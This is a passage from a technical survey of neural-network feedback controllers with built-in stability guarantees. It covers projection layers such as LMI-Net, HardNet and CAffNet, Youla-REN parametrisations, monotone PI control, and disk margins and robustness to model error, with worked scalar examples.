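LMI-Net has to satisfy the matrix inequality for a gain and its certificate, $F(y) \succeq 0$, where $y$ again lists the entries of $Q$ and $Y$, and $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Projecting onto the set of solutions directly is hard. Tang and colleagues therefore add a second unknown, a symmetric matrix $X$, and split the condition in two:

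$$X = F(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \succeq 0$$

The first part is a set of linear equations. The second says that $X$ belongs to the positive semidefinite cone, the set of symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Projecting onto either one alone is easy, and the Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections. It keeps a working pair $z = (\bar y, \bar X)$ and repeats four steps:

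1. Find the pair $w = (y, X)$ that satisfies $X = F(y)$ and is close to $z$, with $y$ also close to the network's output $\hat y$. This takes one linear solve.
2. Reflect $z$ through $w$ to get $2w - z$.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix part of $2w - z$ and set the negative ones to zero. Call the result $v$.
4. Replace $z$ with $z + v - w$.

After the last iteration, the layer carries out step 1 once more and returns $y$.

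If the entries of $F(y)$ form the vector $c + Ly$, and $\bar x$ contains the entries of $\bar X$, the linear solve in step 1 is

$$y = \left[(1 + 2\sigma)I + L^{\mathsf T}L\right]^{-1}\left(2\sigma\hat y + \bar y + L^{\mathsf T}(\bar x - c)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how strongly $\hat y$ attracts the solution. The formula in the paper has $I$ in place of $(1 + 2\sigma)I$ and scales $2\sigma\hat y + \bar y$ down by the same factor, although the convergence proof assumes the exact step. The slip matters little in the gain experiment, where $\sigma = 0.01$ and the missing factor is 1.02.

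A scalar example shows how the iterations behave. Let the plant be $x' = 0.9x + u$ with $u = -yx$. Deviations must decay at a rate of at least 0.1, so the condition is $F(y) = y - 1 \ge 0$. Suppose the network returns $\hat y = 0$ and the iterations start from $\bar y = 0$ and $\bar X = -1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Iterations | Output $y$ | Growth rate $0.9 - y$ | Condition | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
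| 1 | 0.333 | 0.567 | fails | unstable |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.233 | fails | unstable |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.011 | fails | unstable |
| 4 | 1.000 | −0.100 | holds | stable |
| 5 | 1.037 | −0.137 | holds | stable |
| 11 | 0.9986 | −0.0986 | fails | stable |

The output overshoots the boundary, drops slightly below it, then settles at 1. After eleven iterations the certificate is invalid, but the loop is stable. Similarly, in LMI-Net's measured results, the unstable loops disappeared well before the last violations did.

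The theorem of Tang and colleagues assumes that the two sets are closed and convex and that they intersect. Then $z$ converges to a fixed point, and $w$ converges to a point in both sets, so the limit of $y$ satisfies the inequality. The theorem does not give a number of iterations after which the inequality holds. Because the returned $y$ comes from the linear solve, $F(y)$ can have a small negative eigenvalue after any finite number of iterations.

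A designer could close this gap by projecting onto a slightly stricter condition, $F(y) \succeq \varepsilon I$. If some $y$ satisfies it, the output converges to a point with a margin of $\varepsilon$, so the original inequality holds after a finite number of iterations. In the scalar case, requiring $y \ge 1.01$ keeps the output above 1 from the fourth iteration onwards. The number of iterations needed still varies from plant to plant, so the eigenvalue check suggested earlier would remain sensible.

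Training requires the derivative of the layer's output with respect to $\hat y$. Differentiating through all 500 iterations would be slow, so Tang and colleagues use the fixed point instead. If one iteration is the map $\Phi$, the fixed point satisfies $z = \Phi(z, \hat y)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\left(I - \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial\hat y} = \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\hat y}$$

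Backpropagation needs only the product of $\partial z/\partial\hat y$ with one vector, which takes a single linear solve. In practice, the derivative is approximate because the program evaluates it at the last iterate instead of at the true fixed point.

### Several conditions at once

The one-ReLU formula handles a single linear condition. A real controller usually has to respect limits on its inputs as well, and perhaps avoid obstacles. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended the formula to conditions of the form $l \le Hy \le h$, where $H$, $l$ and $h$ may all depend on the network's input:

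$$y = \hat y + H^+\left[\max(0,\ l - H\hat y) - \max(0,\ H\hat y - h)\right], \qquad H^+ = H^{\mathsf T}(HH^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

HardNet changes the output so that each violated condition is met at its boundary, and the entries of $Hy$ for conditions that already held stay the same. The rows of $H$ must be linearly independent, so there can be at most as many rows as outputs. Limits on every control input already use that many rows, so a controller with two or more control inputs can't use HardNet to enforce those limits together with a Lyapunov condition.

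*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. If the network's output violates any condition, the layer takes each subset of the conditions that is no larger than the number of outputs and projects the output onto the points where those conditions hold with equality. It then discards every candidate that violates another condition and returns the one closest to the original output. Two control inputs with upper and lower limits and one Lyapunov condition give five inequalities and 15 candidates. A second trained network can also move each candidate along the boundary, which helps when the nearest permitted point isn't the best one for the task.

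Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FESSNC*, treat plants with random noise. They train the controller with hinge penalties for stability and safety, and then apply two corrections. The stability correction has the same form as that of Donti and colleagues:

$$u - \frac{\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}V - cV)}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\nabla V$$

Here $\mathcal{L}V$ is the expected rate of change of $V$, including the effect of the noise, and $c$ is negative. The theorem behind this correction requires a bounded state space, but noise can carry even a stable system arbitrarily far. The method therefore first applies a safety correction that confines the state to a bounded region.

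Applying two corrections in sequence can fail, because the second may violate the condition that the first enforces. Suppose that, at some state, safety requires $u_1 \ge 0$ and stability requires $u_1 + u_2 \le -1$, and the network returns $(0, 0)$. The safety correction changes nothing. The stability correction then moves the output to $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which is no longer safe. HardNet and CAffNet enforce both conditions together and return $(0, -1)$.

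Zhang and colleagues prove that for every suitable safe region there is a $V$ for which some controller is both safe and stable. This result does not guarantee that their sequence of corrections finds such a controller for the $V$ that training produces. The problem does not arise if $V$ is built from the safety function so that both corrections push in the same direction. In their bicycle simulations, every run stayed safe and reached its target. They also synchronised 50 coupled model neurons, a plant with 100 states.

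| Layer | Conditions | Computation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donti and colleagues | decrease of a known $V$ | one ReLU, or iteration if the disturbance limit depends on the input | matrix inequality has a solution |
| LMI-Net | matrix inequality | iteration, exact only in the limit | inequality has a solution |
| HardNet | linear, at most one two-sided condition per output | formula | independent rows, a permitted output exists |
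| CAffNet | any number of linear conditions | formula for each candidate | a permitted output exists |
| FESSNC | expected decrease of $V$, and safety | two formulas in sequence | an input for every state, bounded region |

### Whether the layer limits what the network can learn

A layer that always returned $-1.5x$ would stabilise the plant in the first example but leave nothing to learn. Min and Azizan prove that projection does not restrict a network in this way. For an exact projection onto a convex set, this follows because moving a point outside the set to the nearest point in the set brings it closer to every point in the set. If the ideal controller satisfies the condition, the projected network is at least as close to it as the original network was. This argument applies to the layer of Donti and colleagues for a given $V$, and to LMI-Net in the limit.

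HardNet does not always choose the nearest permitted point, so it can increase the error by a factor of up to $1 + 2\|H^+\|\|H\|$. This factor is large when two conditions are almost parallel. Suppose the conditions are $u_1 \le 1$ and $u_1 + 0.01u_2 \le 0$, and the network returns $(1, 0)$. HardNet leaves $u_1$ at 1 and sets $u_2$ to −100, although a permitted point lies only about 1 away. If the range of inputs is bounded and $H$ varies continuously over it, the factor has a finite maximum, so a sufficiently accurate network can still come as close as desired to any permitted function. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for CAffNet without requiring independent rows.

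Hard constraints can also improve accuracy outside the training range. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of a function between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. The output had to avoid certain regions. The mean squared error was 1.85 for a plain network, 2.36 for one trained with a penalty and 0.16 for HardNet. The largest violation was 3.16 without the penalty and 3.70 with it, so the penalty did not help beyond the training points. The function was a simple curve rather than a controller, and the constraints lay close enough to the curve to reveal much of its shape.

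Training the network with the layer in place also seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues added their projection to an already trained network that steered a simulated vehicle, the vehicle got stuck near an obstacle. It came close to its goal when the network was trained with the layer. In a similar task with two obstacles, Min and Azizan compared HardNet with a quadratic program that makes the smallest safe change to a fixed controller. Neither method violated the safety conditions, but HardNet's average cost was 519 and the quadratic program's was 948. A network trained with a penalty had a lower cost, 480, but violated the conditions.

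The layer can also remove some or all of the gradient during training. In the first example, it changes every network output above −1.5 at $x = 1$ to exactly −1.5. A small change in such an output does not affect the loss, so that state contributes nothing to the gradient. With several inputs, the layer removes only the part of the gradient along $\eta$.

### When no output satisfies the condition

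All these guarantees assume that a permitted output exists, which depends on the Lyapunov function as well as the plant. Consider a mass with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, so that $x_1' = x_2$ and $x_2' = u$, and take $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ with a required decay rate of 1. At $(1, 0)$, $V'$ is zero whatever the input, but it should be at most −1, so no input is permitted. At the nearby state $(1, 0.01)$, the input must be about −51 or lower.

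The function $V = x_1^2 + (x_1 + x_2)^2$ avoids this problem. The input has no effect on $V$ when $x_2 = -x_1$, but $V$ already decays at a rate of 2 in those states. At $(1, 0)$ an input of −1 is enough. For linear plants, Donti and colleagues find a suitable function automatically by solving for $P$ and $K$ together. FESSNC avoids the problem by giving every state variable its own input, so that away from the equilibrium some input can always lower $V$. Most machines don't have an input for every state variable. A motor changes a joint's speed directly, but its angle only through the speed. Zhang and colleagues leave such plants to future work.

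Limits on the input can also leave the set empty. In the plant $x' = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, a decay rate of 1 is possible only when $|x|$ is at most 2/3, and beyond $|x| = 1$ no permitted input stops the state from growing. A large enough disturbance can do the same. If the disturbance $w$ is bounded only by $|w| \le |u|$, it can cancel any input, so no feedback stabilises this plant in the worst case.

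A layer can still return a number when the permitted set is empty, so the designer needs a separate test for this case. Tang and colleagues removed plants that no gain can stabilise from both their training and test data. When a plant is barely controllable, the layer may return an enormous input. With $x' = x + 0.01u$, for example, the condition at $x = 1$ requires an input of −150 or lower, and the layer returns one even if the motor cannot supply it.

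### Kinks, jumps and sampling

The ReLU in a projection layer gives the controller a kink wherever the correction switches on. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) points out that networks with such layers are locally Lipschitz (their slope is locally bounded) but not smooth. Controllers defined as the solution of an optimisation problem can even be discontinuous. A discontinuous controller can make digital hardware switch rapidly back and forth, and some proofs need smoothness.

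CAffNet's output can jump, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to ties between candidates, but a jump can also occur with a single condition. Suppose the condition is $u_1 \le 0$ and the second network outputs a shift of 1 in $u_2$. The output $(-0.001, 0)$ is permitted and stays unchanged, while $(0.001, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. According to Zhao and colleagues, the state still cannot leave the safe set, but the sudden changes in command may strain a motor.

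Mestres and colleagues propose a smooth alternative. Write the conditions as $A_i + B_i^{\mathsf T}u < 0$. Their controller minimises

$$-\sum_i \frac{\|B_i\|^2 + \|u\|^2}{2(A_i + B_i^{\mathsf T}u)}$$

This sum grows without bound as any condition approaches failure, so the input that minimizes it lies strictly inside the permitted set and varies smoothly with $A_i$ and $B_i$. With one condition and one input, the minimizing input is $u = -(A + \sqrt{A^2 + B^4})/B$. In the first example, $A = 3x^2$ and $B = 2x$, so $u = -4x$, which is about 2.7 times as strong as the minimum required input of $-1.5x$.

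With more conditions there is no formula, so Mestres and colleagues train a network to approximate the minimum. The approximation is smooth but no longer guaranteed to satisfy the conditions. Adding HardNet's layer restores the guarantee but removes the smoothness. In a simulation with obstacles, the smooth network brought the state only into a small neighbourhood of the target, while with HardNet's layer the state converged to the target. They leave open whether a network can be smooth, satisfy the conditions exactly and still approximate every permitted controller.

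Sampling also puts an upper limit on the gain, as described earlier, and a layer that bounds $V'$ does not enforce it. In the first example, the layer accepts $u = -50x$ because it makes $V$ fall very quickly at that instant. If the controller updates every 0.1 time units, the state $x = 1$ becomes −4.2 after one interval and the loop is unstable. At this interval, any gain more negative than about −20 destabilises the plant, and the layer allows all of them. A designer would have to state the condition for the sampled plant or add a limit on the input.

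### Run time and the accuracy of the equations

Layers that use a formula are fast when there are few conditions. In the two-obstacle task, HardNet took 2.7 milliseconds to run the test set, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the penalty-trained network and 579 milliseconds for the quadratic program. Training HardNet took 370 minutes instead of 255.

CAffNet is slower than HardNet because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,000 optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 conditions and 1,023 candidates per problem. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for the whole set, HardNet 0.002 seconds and a standard solver 26 seconds, but HardNet broke almost every equality because there were too many conditions for its formula. CAffNet-Lite, a reduced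 version that considers only single conditions and the largest subsets, has 473 candidates per problem and took 0.7 seconds with the same results as CAffNet.

LMI-Net's computation time depends on the number of iterations, each of which computes the eigenvalues of a matrix whose size grows with the size of the plant. But LMI-Net runs only when the plant's parameters change, whereas the layer of Donti and colleagues must run at every control step.

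A layer enforces the condition exactly as the designer wrote it, including any mistake. For the task of finding an invariant ellipsoid, Tang and colleagues print the matrix inequality with $-\alpha P$, although their derivation gives $+\alpha P$. For the plant $x' = -0.1x + w$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w$ between −1 and 1, the correct inequality certifies only intervals of ±10 or wider. The printed version would also certify ±5.8, even though a constant disturbance of 1 can push the state out of that interval. The inequality for their gain task has the correct sign.

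The stability condition must also use the correct plant parameters. For example, the corrected input $u = -1.5x$ stabilises $x' = x + u$, but if the plant is actually $x' = 2x + u$, the state grows at a rate of 0.5.

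## Controller families that are stable for every setting of the weights

A projection layer corrects a network's output. Designers can also build stability into the controller itself by choosing a form that stabilises the modelled plant for every setting of the weights. Ordinary gradient training then cannot produce a controller that destabilises that plant, even if training stops early or uses a poorly chosen objective.

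### Feeding back only the prediction error

Most of these families come from the Youla parametrisation, which Youla and Kučera developed separately in the 1970s. Take a stable plant with output $y = Gu + v$, where $G$ turns the history of inputs into an output and $v$ is the combined effect of all disturbances. The controller runs a copy of $G$ on the inputs it has applied and feeds back only the difference between the measured and the predicted output:

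$$\tilde y = y - Gu, \qquad u = \mathcal{Q}(\tilde y)$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ (unrelated to the matrix $Q$ in the earlier inequalities) is any stable operator, meaning a system with memory whose output dies out if its input does. With an exact model, $\tilde y = v$, so the control input is $u = \mathcal{Q}(v)$ and the output is $G\mathcal{Q}(v) + v$. Since $v$ does not depend on $u$, the disturbance passes through $\mathcal{Q}$ and then $G$, both stable, with no feedback loop. The output therefore dies out whenever $v$ does.

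Conversely, the family includes every controller that stabilises the plant. Any such controller gives a stable map from $v$ to $u$, and using that map as $\mathcal{Q}$ reproduces the controller. Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, prove both directions for stable nonlinear plants whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input.

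For the plant $x^+ = 0.5x + u + w$, the ordinary feedback law $u = kx$ is stable only for $k$ between −1.5 and 0.5. The Youla controller instead simulates $\hat x^+ = 0.5\hat x + u$ and applies $u = q\tilde y$, where $\tilde y = x - \hat x$ is the prediction error. This error follows $\tilde y^+ = 0.5\tilde y + w$, which does not depend on $q$, so the loop is stable for every $q$. It can still perform very badly. With $q = -100$, a disturbance that moves the state to 1 leads to a state of −99.5 one step later, although the state is within 0.01 of zero after 20 steps.

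If the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the prediction error grows by 20% per step, and the scheme fails. An unstable plant needs an observer, which corrects the simulated state with each measurement, and a base controller that already stabilises the loop:

$$\hat x^+ = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x), \qquad u = K\hat x + \mathcal{Q}(y - C\hat x)$$

The matrix $C$ gives the measured part of the state, and the designer chooses $K$ and $L$ so that $A + BK$ and $A - LC$ are stable. The estimation error evolves according to $A - LC$, and again $u$ does not affect it.

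*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with a neural network as $\mathcal{Q}$. For linear plants, the form covers exactly the controllers that make the loop contracting and Lipschitz. In a contracting loop, two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge exponentially. In a Lipschitz loop, a change in the disturbances changes the response by at most a fixed multiple of the change's size. Contraction applies along every trajectory, including those absent from training, whereas ordinary stability concerns a single equilibrium.

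### Networks with stable memory

The network used as $\mathcal{Q}$ must itself be stable for any weights. With a single memory state, one could use $q^+ = \tanh(\theta)\,q + \tilde y$, which is stable because $\tanh(\theta)$ stays between −1 and 1 for any real $\theta$ that training chooses.

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) extend this idea to many states and nonlinear units. The memory $q$ and the unit outputs $z$ follow

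$$q^+ = A_q q + B_1 z + B_2\tilde y + b_q, \qquad z = \sigma(C_1 q + D_{11}z + D_{12}\tilde y + b_z)$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. Because $z$ appears on both sides, the controller has to solve for it at every step, which can be slow in large networks. A fixed formula turns any list of real numbers into matrices that make the network contracting and Lipschitz. The designer can also set the Lipschitz bound in advance. RENs can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system, and they include ordinary recurrent networks and stable linear systems as special cases. Barbara and colleagues call the combined controller a Youla-REN.

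### Where nonlinear plants lose incremental stability

When the controller measures the full state of a nonlinear plant exactly, the one-step prediction error $x_t - f(x_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$ equals the latest disturbance, and the linear result carries over if the base controller already makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. When the controller estimates the state with an observer, the loop may no longer be contracting. Barbara and colleagues demonstrate this with the loop

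$$x^+ = 0.5|x| + u + w, \qquad \hat x^+ = 0.5|\hat x| + u, \qquad u = \min(2.5 - 5(x - \hat x),\ 0)$$

The plant, the observer and the feedback rule are each contracting and Lipschitz. But because of the absolute values, the error $x - \hat x$ depends on $\hat x$ and therefore on $u$, so the effect of the disturbance now feeds back through a loop. Under a constant disturbance of 2, the state settles at about −1.44 if $x$ and $\hat x$ start at 0 and −1, but cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3 if they start at −1 and 0.

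The loop still cannot diverge. At each step, the size of the error is at most half its previous size plus 2, so it ends up no larger than 4, whatever $\mathcal{Q}$ does. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version, which they call *d-tube contraction*. Two runs with the same inputs end up within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance, and without disturbances they converge to each other.

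One way to restore full contraction is to limit the gain of $\mathcal{Q}$ so that the product of its Lipschitz bound and that of the path from its output back to the prediction error is below 1. Another is to measure the disturbances. Galimberti and colleagues show that if the controller receives the input disturbance one step late, a suitable choice of free operator makes the closed loop around a stable plant exponentially or incrementally stable.

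Galimberti and colleagues also describe a version with a base controller for unstable plants, but their theorem still assumes that the plant itself is incrementally stable. Their model runs without correction from measurements, so on an unstable plant its error would grow, as in the example with the coefficient of 1.2. Unstable plants therefore need the observer in the Youla-REN.

### Short training runs and an uncertain pole mass

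Barbara and colleagues tested whether controllers trained on short simulations stay stable in longer ones. Their plant was a well-known unstable system with two states, whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin. They trained on 100-second runs and compared the Youla-REN with a "residual" controller, in which a REN received the measurement instead of the prediction error and added its output to that of the same base controller.

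Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The residual controller never came close to that cost, and some versions were unstable during training. The versions saved after 1,500 and 4,000 epochs had a lower cost than the base controller and looked stable over the training horizon, but both proved unstable in longer runs.

Another test used a linearised cart-pole with a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The networks trained on batches of 64 random masses. Because the observer used a fixed mass of 0.2 kg, the prediction error depended on the input, so the Youla-REN needed a limit on its gain. The main comparison was with a residual controller that used an LSTM (a common recurrent network) and had no stability guarantee.

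The LSTM controller performed well at most masses but was unstable at the lightest ones. At those masses, it behaved almost like the Youla-REN within the training horizon but diverged soon afterwards. In runs eight times as long as the training runs, the Youla-REN was stable at every mass tested, and its cost was close to that of a steady-state optimal controller designed for the true mass.

Networks that replaced the base controller entirely did worse. Training them from many random initial weights did not reliably produce a stabilising controller, and the best LSTM became unstable beyond the training horizon. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training and more tuning might fix this.

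The test masses came from the training range, so the experiments test a shift from short runs to long ones, not a shift to unfamiliar plants. None of the competing networks had a stability penalty.

An ablation shows why feeding back the prediction error works better than feeding back the measurement. When Barbara and colleagues limited a residual REN's gain so that it too was guaranteed to be stable, its performance dropped sharply. The limit has to be much stricter than the Youla form's because the input affects the measurement much more than it affects the prediction error. With the filters before each network included, the paper's limits allow the Youla form about 230 times as much gain as the residual form at any frequency. Replacing the nonlinear network with a linear one also raised the cost considerably.

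A third experiment used a cost function that did not reward stability. It penalized control effort, with a large extra penalty above a soft limit, so the policy with the lowest cost was to do nothing, which left the plant unstable. The Youla-REN achieved a much lower cost than the base controller and kept the loop stable.

### Magnitude from one network, direction from another

A controller that responds only to disturbances can have trouble learning simple reactions to the state. Even $u = Kx$ becomes complicated when a network has to compute it from the history of disturbances. And although RENs can approximate contracting systems, no known network can approximate every stable operator. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, therefore split the input into a magnitude and a direction:

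$$u_t = |\mathcal{M}_t(w) + a_t(x_0)|\,D_t(x), \qquad |D_t| \le 1$$

The operator $\mathcal{M}$ is stable, and $a_t$ depends on the starting state and decays over time. The direction $D_t$ depends directly on the state and can come from any network with bounded outputs. The input is never larger than the magnitude, which decays to zero when the disturbances do. If the plant is stable, or a base controller has stabilised it, the state also decays to zero.

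Without a model, the controller cannot calculate the disturbances, so Furieri and colleagues drop $\mathcal{M}$ and keep $|a_t(x_0)|D_t(x)$. The designer then has to know only that the plant is stable. However, the magnitude $|a_t(x_0)|$ fades on a schedule set at the start, so this term adds almost nothing to the base controller's response to a disturbance that arrives late.

In one experiment, controllers were trained to steer two simulated vehicles past each other through a corridor, and then the vehicles' starting areas were swapped. The controllers with a direction term performed about as well as an ordinary network in both tasks. A controller that responded only to disturbances did much worse after the swap. The comparison measured how well the vehicles completed the task and did not count unstable runs.

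### Passive plants such as traffic and power networks

For some plants the stability proof needs no detailed model. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, consider passive plants, which cannot give out more energy than they have stored or received. Formally, for every equilibrium (marked with a star) there is a storage function $S$ with

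$$S' \le -\rho\|y - y^*\|^2 + (y - y^*)^{\mathsf T}(u - u^*)$$

for some positive $\rho$. The plant $y' = -cy + u$ satisfies this for any positive $c$, with $S = (y - y^*)^2/2$.

The controller is a nonlinear version of the proportional-integral (PI) controllers common in industry. For a target output $\bar y$ it applies

$$u = p(\bar y - y) + r(s), \qquad s' = \bar y - y$$

The functions $p$ and $r$ must be strictly monotone, meaning that $(p(a) - p(b))^{\mathsf T}(a - b) > 0$ whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, and likewise for $r$. With one input and one output, this means they are strictly increasing. The integral $s$ keeps changing until the output reaches the target.

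To prove stability, Cui and colleagues add to $S$ a function of $s$ whose rate of change exactly cancels the contribution of $r$. For the sum $V$, this leaves

$$V' \le -\rho\|y - \bar y\|^2 + (y - \bar y)^{\mathsf T}(p(\bar y - y) - p(0))$$

The last term is never positive because $p$ is monotone, so $V$ cannot rise. Cui and colleagues state that $V'$ is zero only at the equilibrium, but the inequality allows $V'$ to be zero whenever the output is on target. The proof therefore needs a further step to show that the system cannot settle into any other behaviour.

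The proof does not use the plant's parameters, so in the example a shift from $c = 1$ to $c = 0.1$ cannot destabilise the loop, whatever the weights. The guarantee fails if $c$ becomes negative, because the plant is then no longer passive.

Cui and colleagues obtain monotone functions by taking the gradient of a convex network, which has positive weights between its layers. This excludes some strictly monotone functions, such as $(z_1 - z_2,\ z_1 + z_2)$, which is not the gradient of any function.

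The controllers were trained on six-second runs of a simulated platoon of 20 vehicles. The monotone controller brought all the vehicles to the target speed with much less control effort than a linear PI controller. An unstructured network with the same layers had an acceptable training cost and looked stable for about ten seconds, then diverged.

Cui and colleagues also trained controllers on a standard simulated power grid with ten generators, using four-second runs with sudden load changes of up to 100 megawatts at up to three generators. The unstructured network caused large oscillations, while the monotone controller returned the grid to 60 hertz, even when the generators could not communicate. On both tasks, they report that the monotone controller's transient cost was at least 30% below that of the best linear controllers. Training the monotone controller on the platoon took about 87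 minutes, compared with 59 for the unstructured network. As in the Youla-REN tests, the unstructured networks were trained without a stability penalty.

### A diffusion model trained on stabilising controllers

A network can also learn to generate members of a stable family, but then its outputs need not belong to the family. Cercola, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *Generative design of stabilizing controllers with diffusion models*, sampled stable second-order plants $G$ and stable operators $\mathcal{Q}$, and computed each controller from the Youla formula

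$$C = \frac{\mathcal{Q}}{1 - G\mathcal{Q}}$$

A diffusion model trained on 200,000 such pairs generates the six coefficients of $\mathcal{Q}$ from a plant, a desired settling time and a limit on how strongly the loop may amplify disturbances.

Sampling from the model does not guarantee stability by construction, although Cercola and colleagues state that it does. Every $\mathcal{Q}$ in the training data is stable, but the sampling procedure does not force the six generated numbers to describe a stable $\mathcal{Q}$. The theory they cite shows that a diffusion model can approximate the training distribution well, which would make unstable samples rare but not impossible. They mention projecting each sample onto the stable set as an option but do not use it.

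The paper reports success on 95.3% of 1,000 new plants, where success means that each performance target is no more than two standard deviations below the average of 15 generated controllers. This test is easier to pass when the 15 controllers vary more. The paper does not report what fraction of samples were stable.

The gap is easy to close for operators this small. A second-order $\mathcal{Q}$ is stable exactly when its three denominator coefficients have the same sign, so a program could reject any sample that fails this test. Passing the coefficients through an exponential would instead make every sample stable. Either change would give the ordinary Youla guarantee, which requires a stable plant and an exact model.

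### What these families require

Training can start only if the plant is stable or the designer already has a controller that stabilises it, and these methods do not help find one. For the cart-pole, Barbara and colleagues first had to tune the base controller's state estimator so that the loop was stable at every mass in the range.

The families can also be conservative. Contraction is a stronger requirement than stability, and a gain limit chosen for the worst case may exclude controllers that would have worked. Monotone controllers can do without an accurate model only if the plant is passive.

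The Youla families depend most heavily on the model. Suppose the coefficient in the first example is 0.6, but the controller simulates the plant with 0.5. The prediction error then depends on the input, and the loop is stable only for $q$ between −7 and 2. With an exact model, the loop would be stable for every $q$, so training on a simulated plant with coefficient 0.5 would not discourage values outside this range.

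## Keeping a guarantee when the true plant differs from the model

A verified Lyapunov function, a projection layer and a Youla controller all guarantee stability for the designer's model, but a real plant always differs somewhat from its model. A certificate that holds with a margin also covers some of these differences, and a short calculation shows how large they can be.

### How much error a certificate tolerates

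Suppose the certificate for the model is $V = |x|^2$ with $V' \le -rV$, and the true rate of change of the state differs from the model's by at most $e$. This error can raise $V$ at a rate of at most $2e|x|$, so on the true plant

$$V' \le -r|x|^2 + 2e|x|$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever $|x|$ exceeds $2e/r$, so with $r = 1$ and $e = 0.05$ the state settles within 0.1 of the equilibrium. This bound can't be improved, because the loop $x' = -0.5x + 0.05$ has these values of $r$ and $e$ and settles at exactly 0.1. For $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$, the distance is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$.

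An error that grows with the state can make the loop unstable. If the error is at most $c|x|$, then $V' \le -(r - 2c)|x|^2$, so the state still converges to zero when $c$ is below $r/2$. For example, the law $u = -1.5x$ was designed for the model $x' = x + u$ with $r = 1$. On the plant $x' = ax + u$, the error is $(a - 1)x$, so the certificate covers every $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The law stabilises the plant exactly when $a$ is below 1.5. The certificate misses the plants with $a$ below 0.5 because it uses only the size of the error, which in those plants pushes the state toward zero.

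The guarantee also depends on the form of the error bound. With $a = 1.4$ and states between −1 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.4. A designer who knows only that number can use the calculation to show that the state settles within 0.8 of zero, while one who knows that the error is at most $0.4|x|$ can prove that the state converges to zero.

A controller can test its error bound $e$ by comparing the measured motion with the model's prediction. A gap larger than $e$ proves the bound wrong, but a smaller gap does not show that the bound holds at states the loop has not visited. Errors are also hard to detect near the equilibrium. With $a = 1.6$ the loop is unstable, but at $x = 0.01$ the gap is only 0.006, and sensor noise may hide it until the state has moved farther from the equilibrium.

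### Margins on the plant's input

Aviation regulators commonly state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins, like those NASA calculated for the F-15. A loop can have large margins of both kinds and still become unstable when gain and phase change slightly together. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, therefore train networks to meet a disk margin, which lets both vary at once. In its symmetric form, the loop must stay stable when the plant's input is multiplied by

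$$\frac{1 + \delta/2}{1 - \delta/2}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha$$

for any complex number $\delta$ of that size, which may differ from one frequency to another. With $\alpha = 0.353$, the value in their experiment, the input's effect can change by any factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or lag by up to 20 degrees.

The law $u = -1.5x$ meets this requirement on $x' = x + u$, since the loop stays stable until the input loses a third of its effect. The failure at $a = 1.5$ is the same limit, because the extra $0.5x$ in the plant equals $-u/3$ under this law and so cancels a third of the input.

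To prove a margin for a neural controller, Junnarkar and colleagues replace each activation function with a condition that it always satisfies. The output $w$ of a ReLU or tanh unit lies between zero and its input $v$, so $w(v - w) \ge 0$. Suppose the controller is $u = -3x + w$, where $w$ is the output of such a unit with input $x$. Then $u$ lies between $-3x$ and $-2x$, whatever the unit's exact shape. If the plant is $x' = x + u$, deviations decay at a rate of at least 1, or at least 0.4 if the input has only 70% of its modeled effect. For larger networks, a matrix inequality combines these quadratic constraints with one that bounds the uncertainty in the plant, and any solution to the inequality includes a Lyapunov function.

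Training alternates between a reinforcement learning step and a search for a certificate. If the search fails, a semidefinite program moves the weights to a nearby controller that has a certificate. The method needs a linear model of the plant, or one whose nonlinearities also satisfy quadratic constraints.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested a network with a guaranteed margin on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, where the maximum reward was 4,000. The network's reward was about 2,250, compared with about 3,000 for networks without a guarantee and about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same margin.

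They computed the margin for a rigid rod, however, and it doesn't cover the flexible one. If the flexible rod is as stiff as steel, the paper's equations imply that near resonance its tip responds about 30 times as strongly as the rigid model predicts, while the margin allows a factor of only 1.43. The margin therefore doesn't explain why the network did well on the flexible rod.

As on the F-15, ordinary tracking errors don't show how much of the margin is left.

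### Lyapunov functions for a known error bound

For nonlinear plants, a designer can build the error bound into the Lyapunov condition. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, consider plants of the form $x' = f(x,u) + Gd$, where the disturbance $d$ has a size of at most $\varepsilon(x)$. They require

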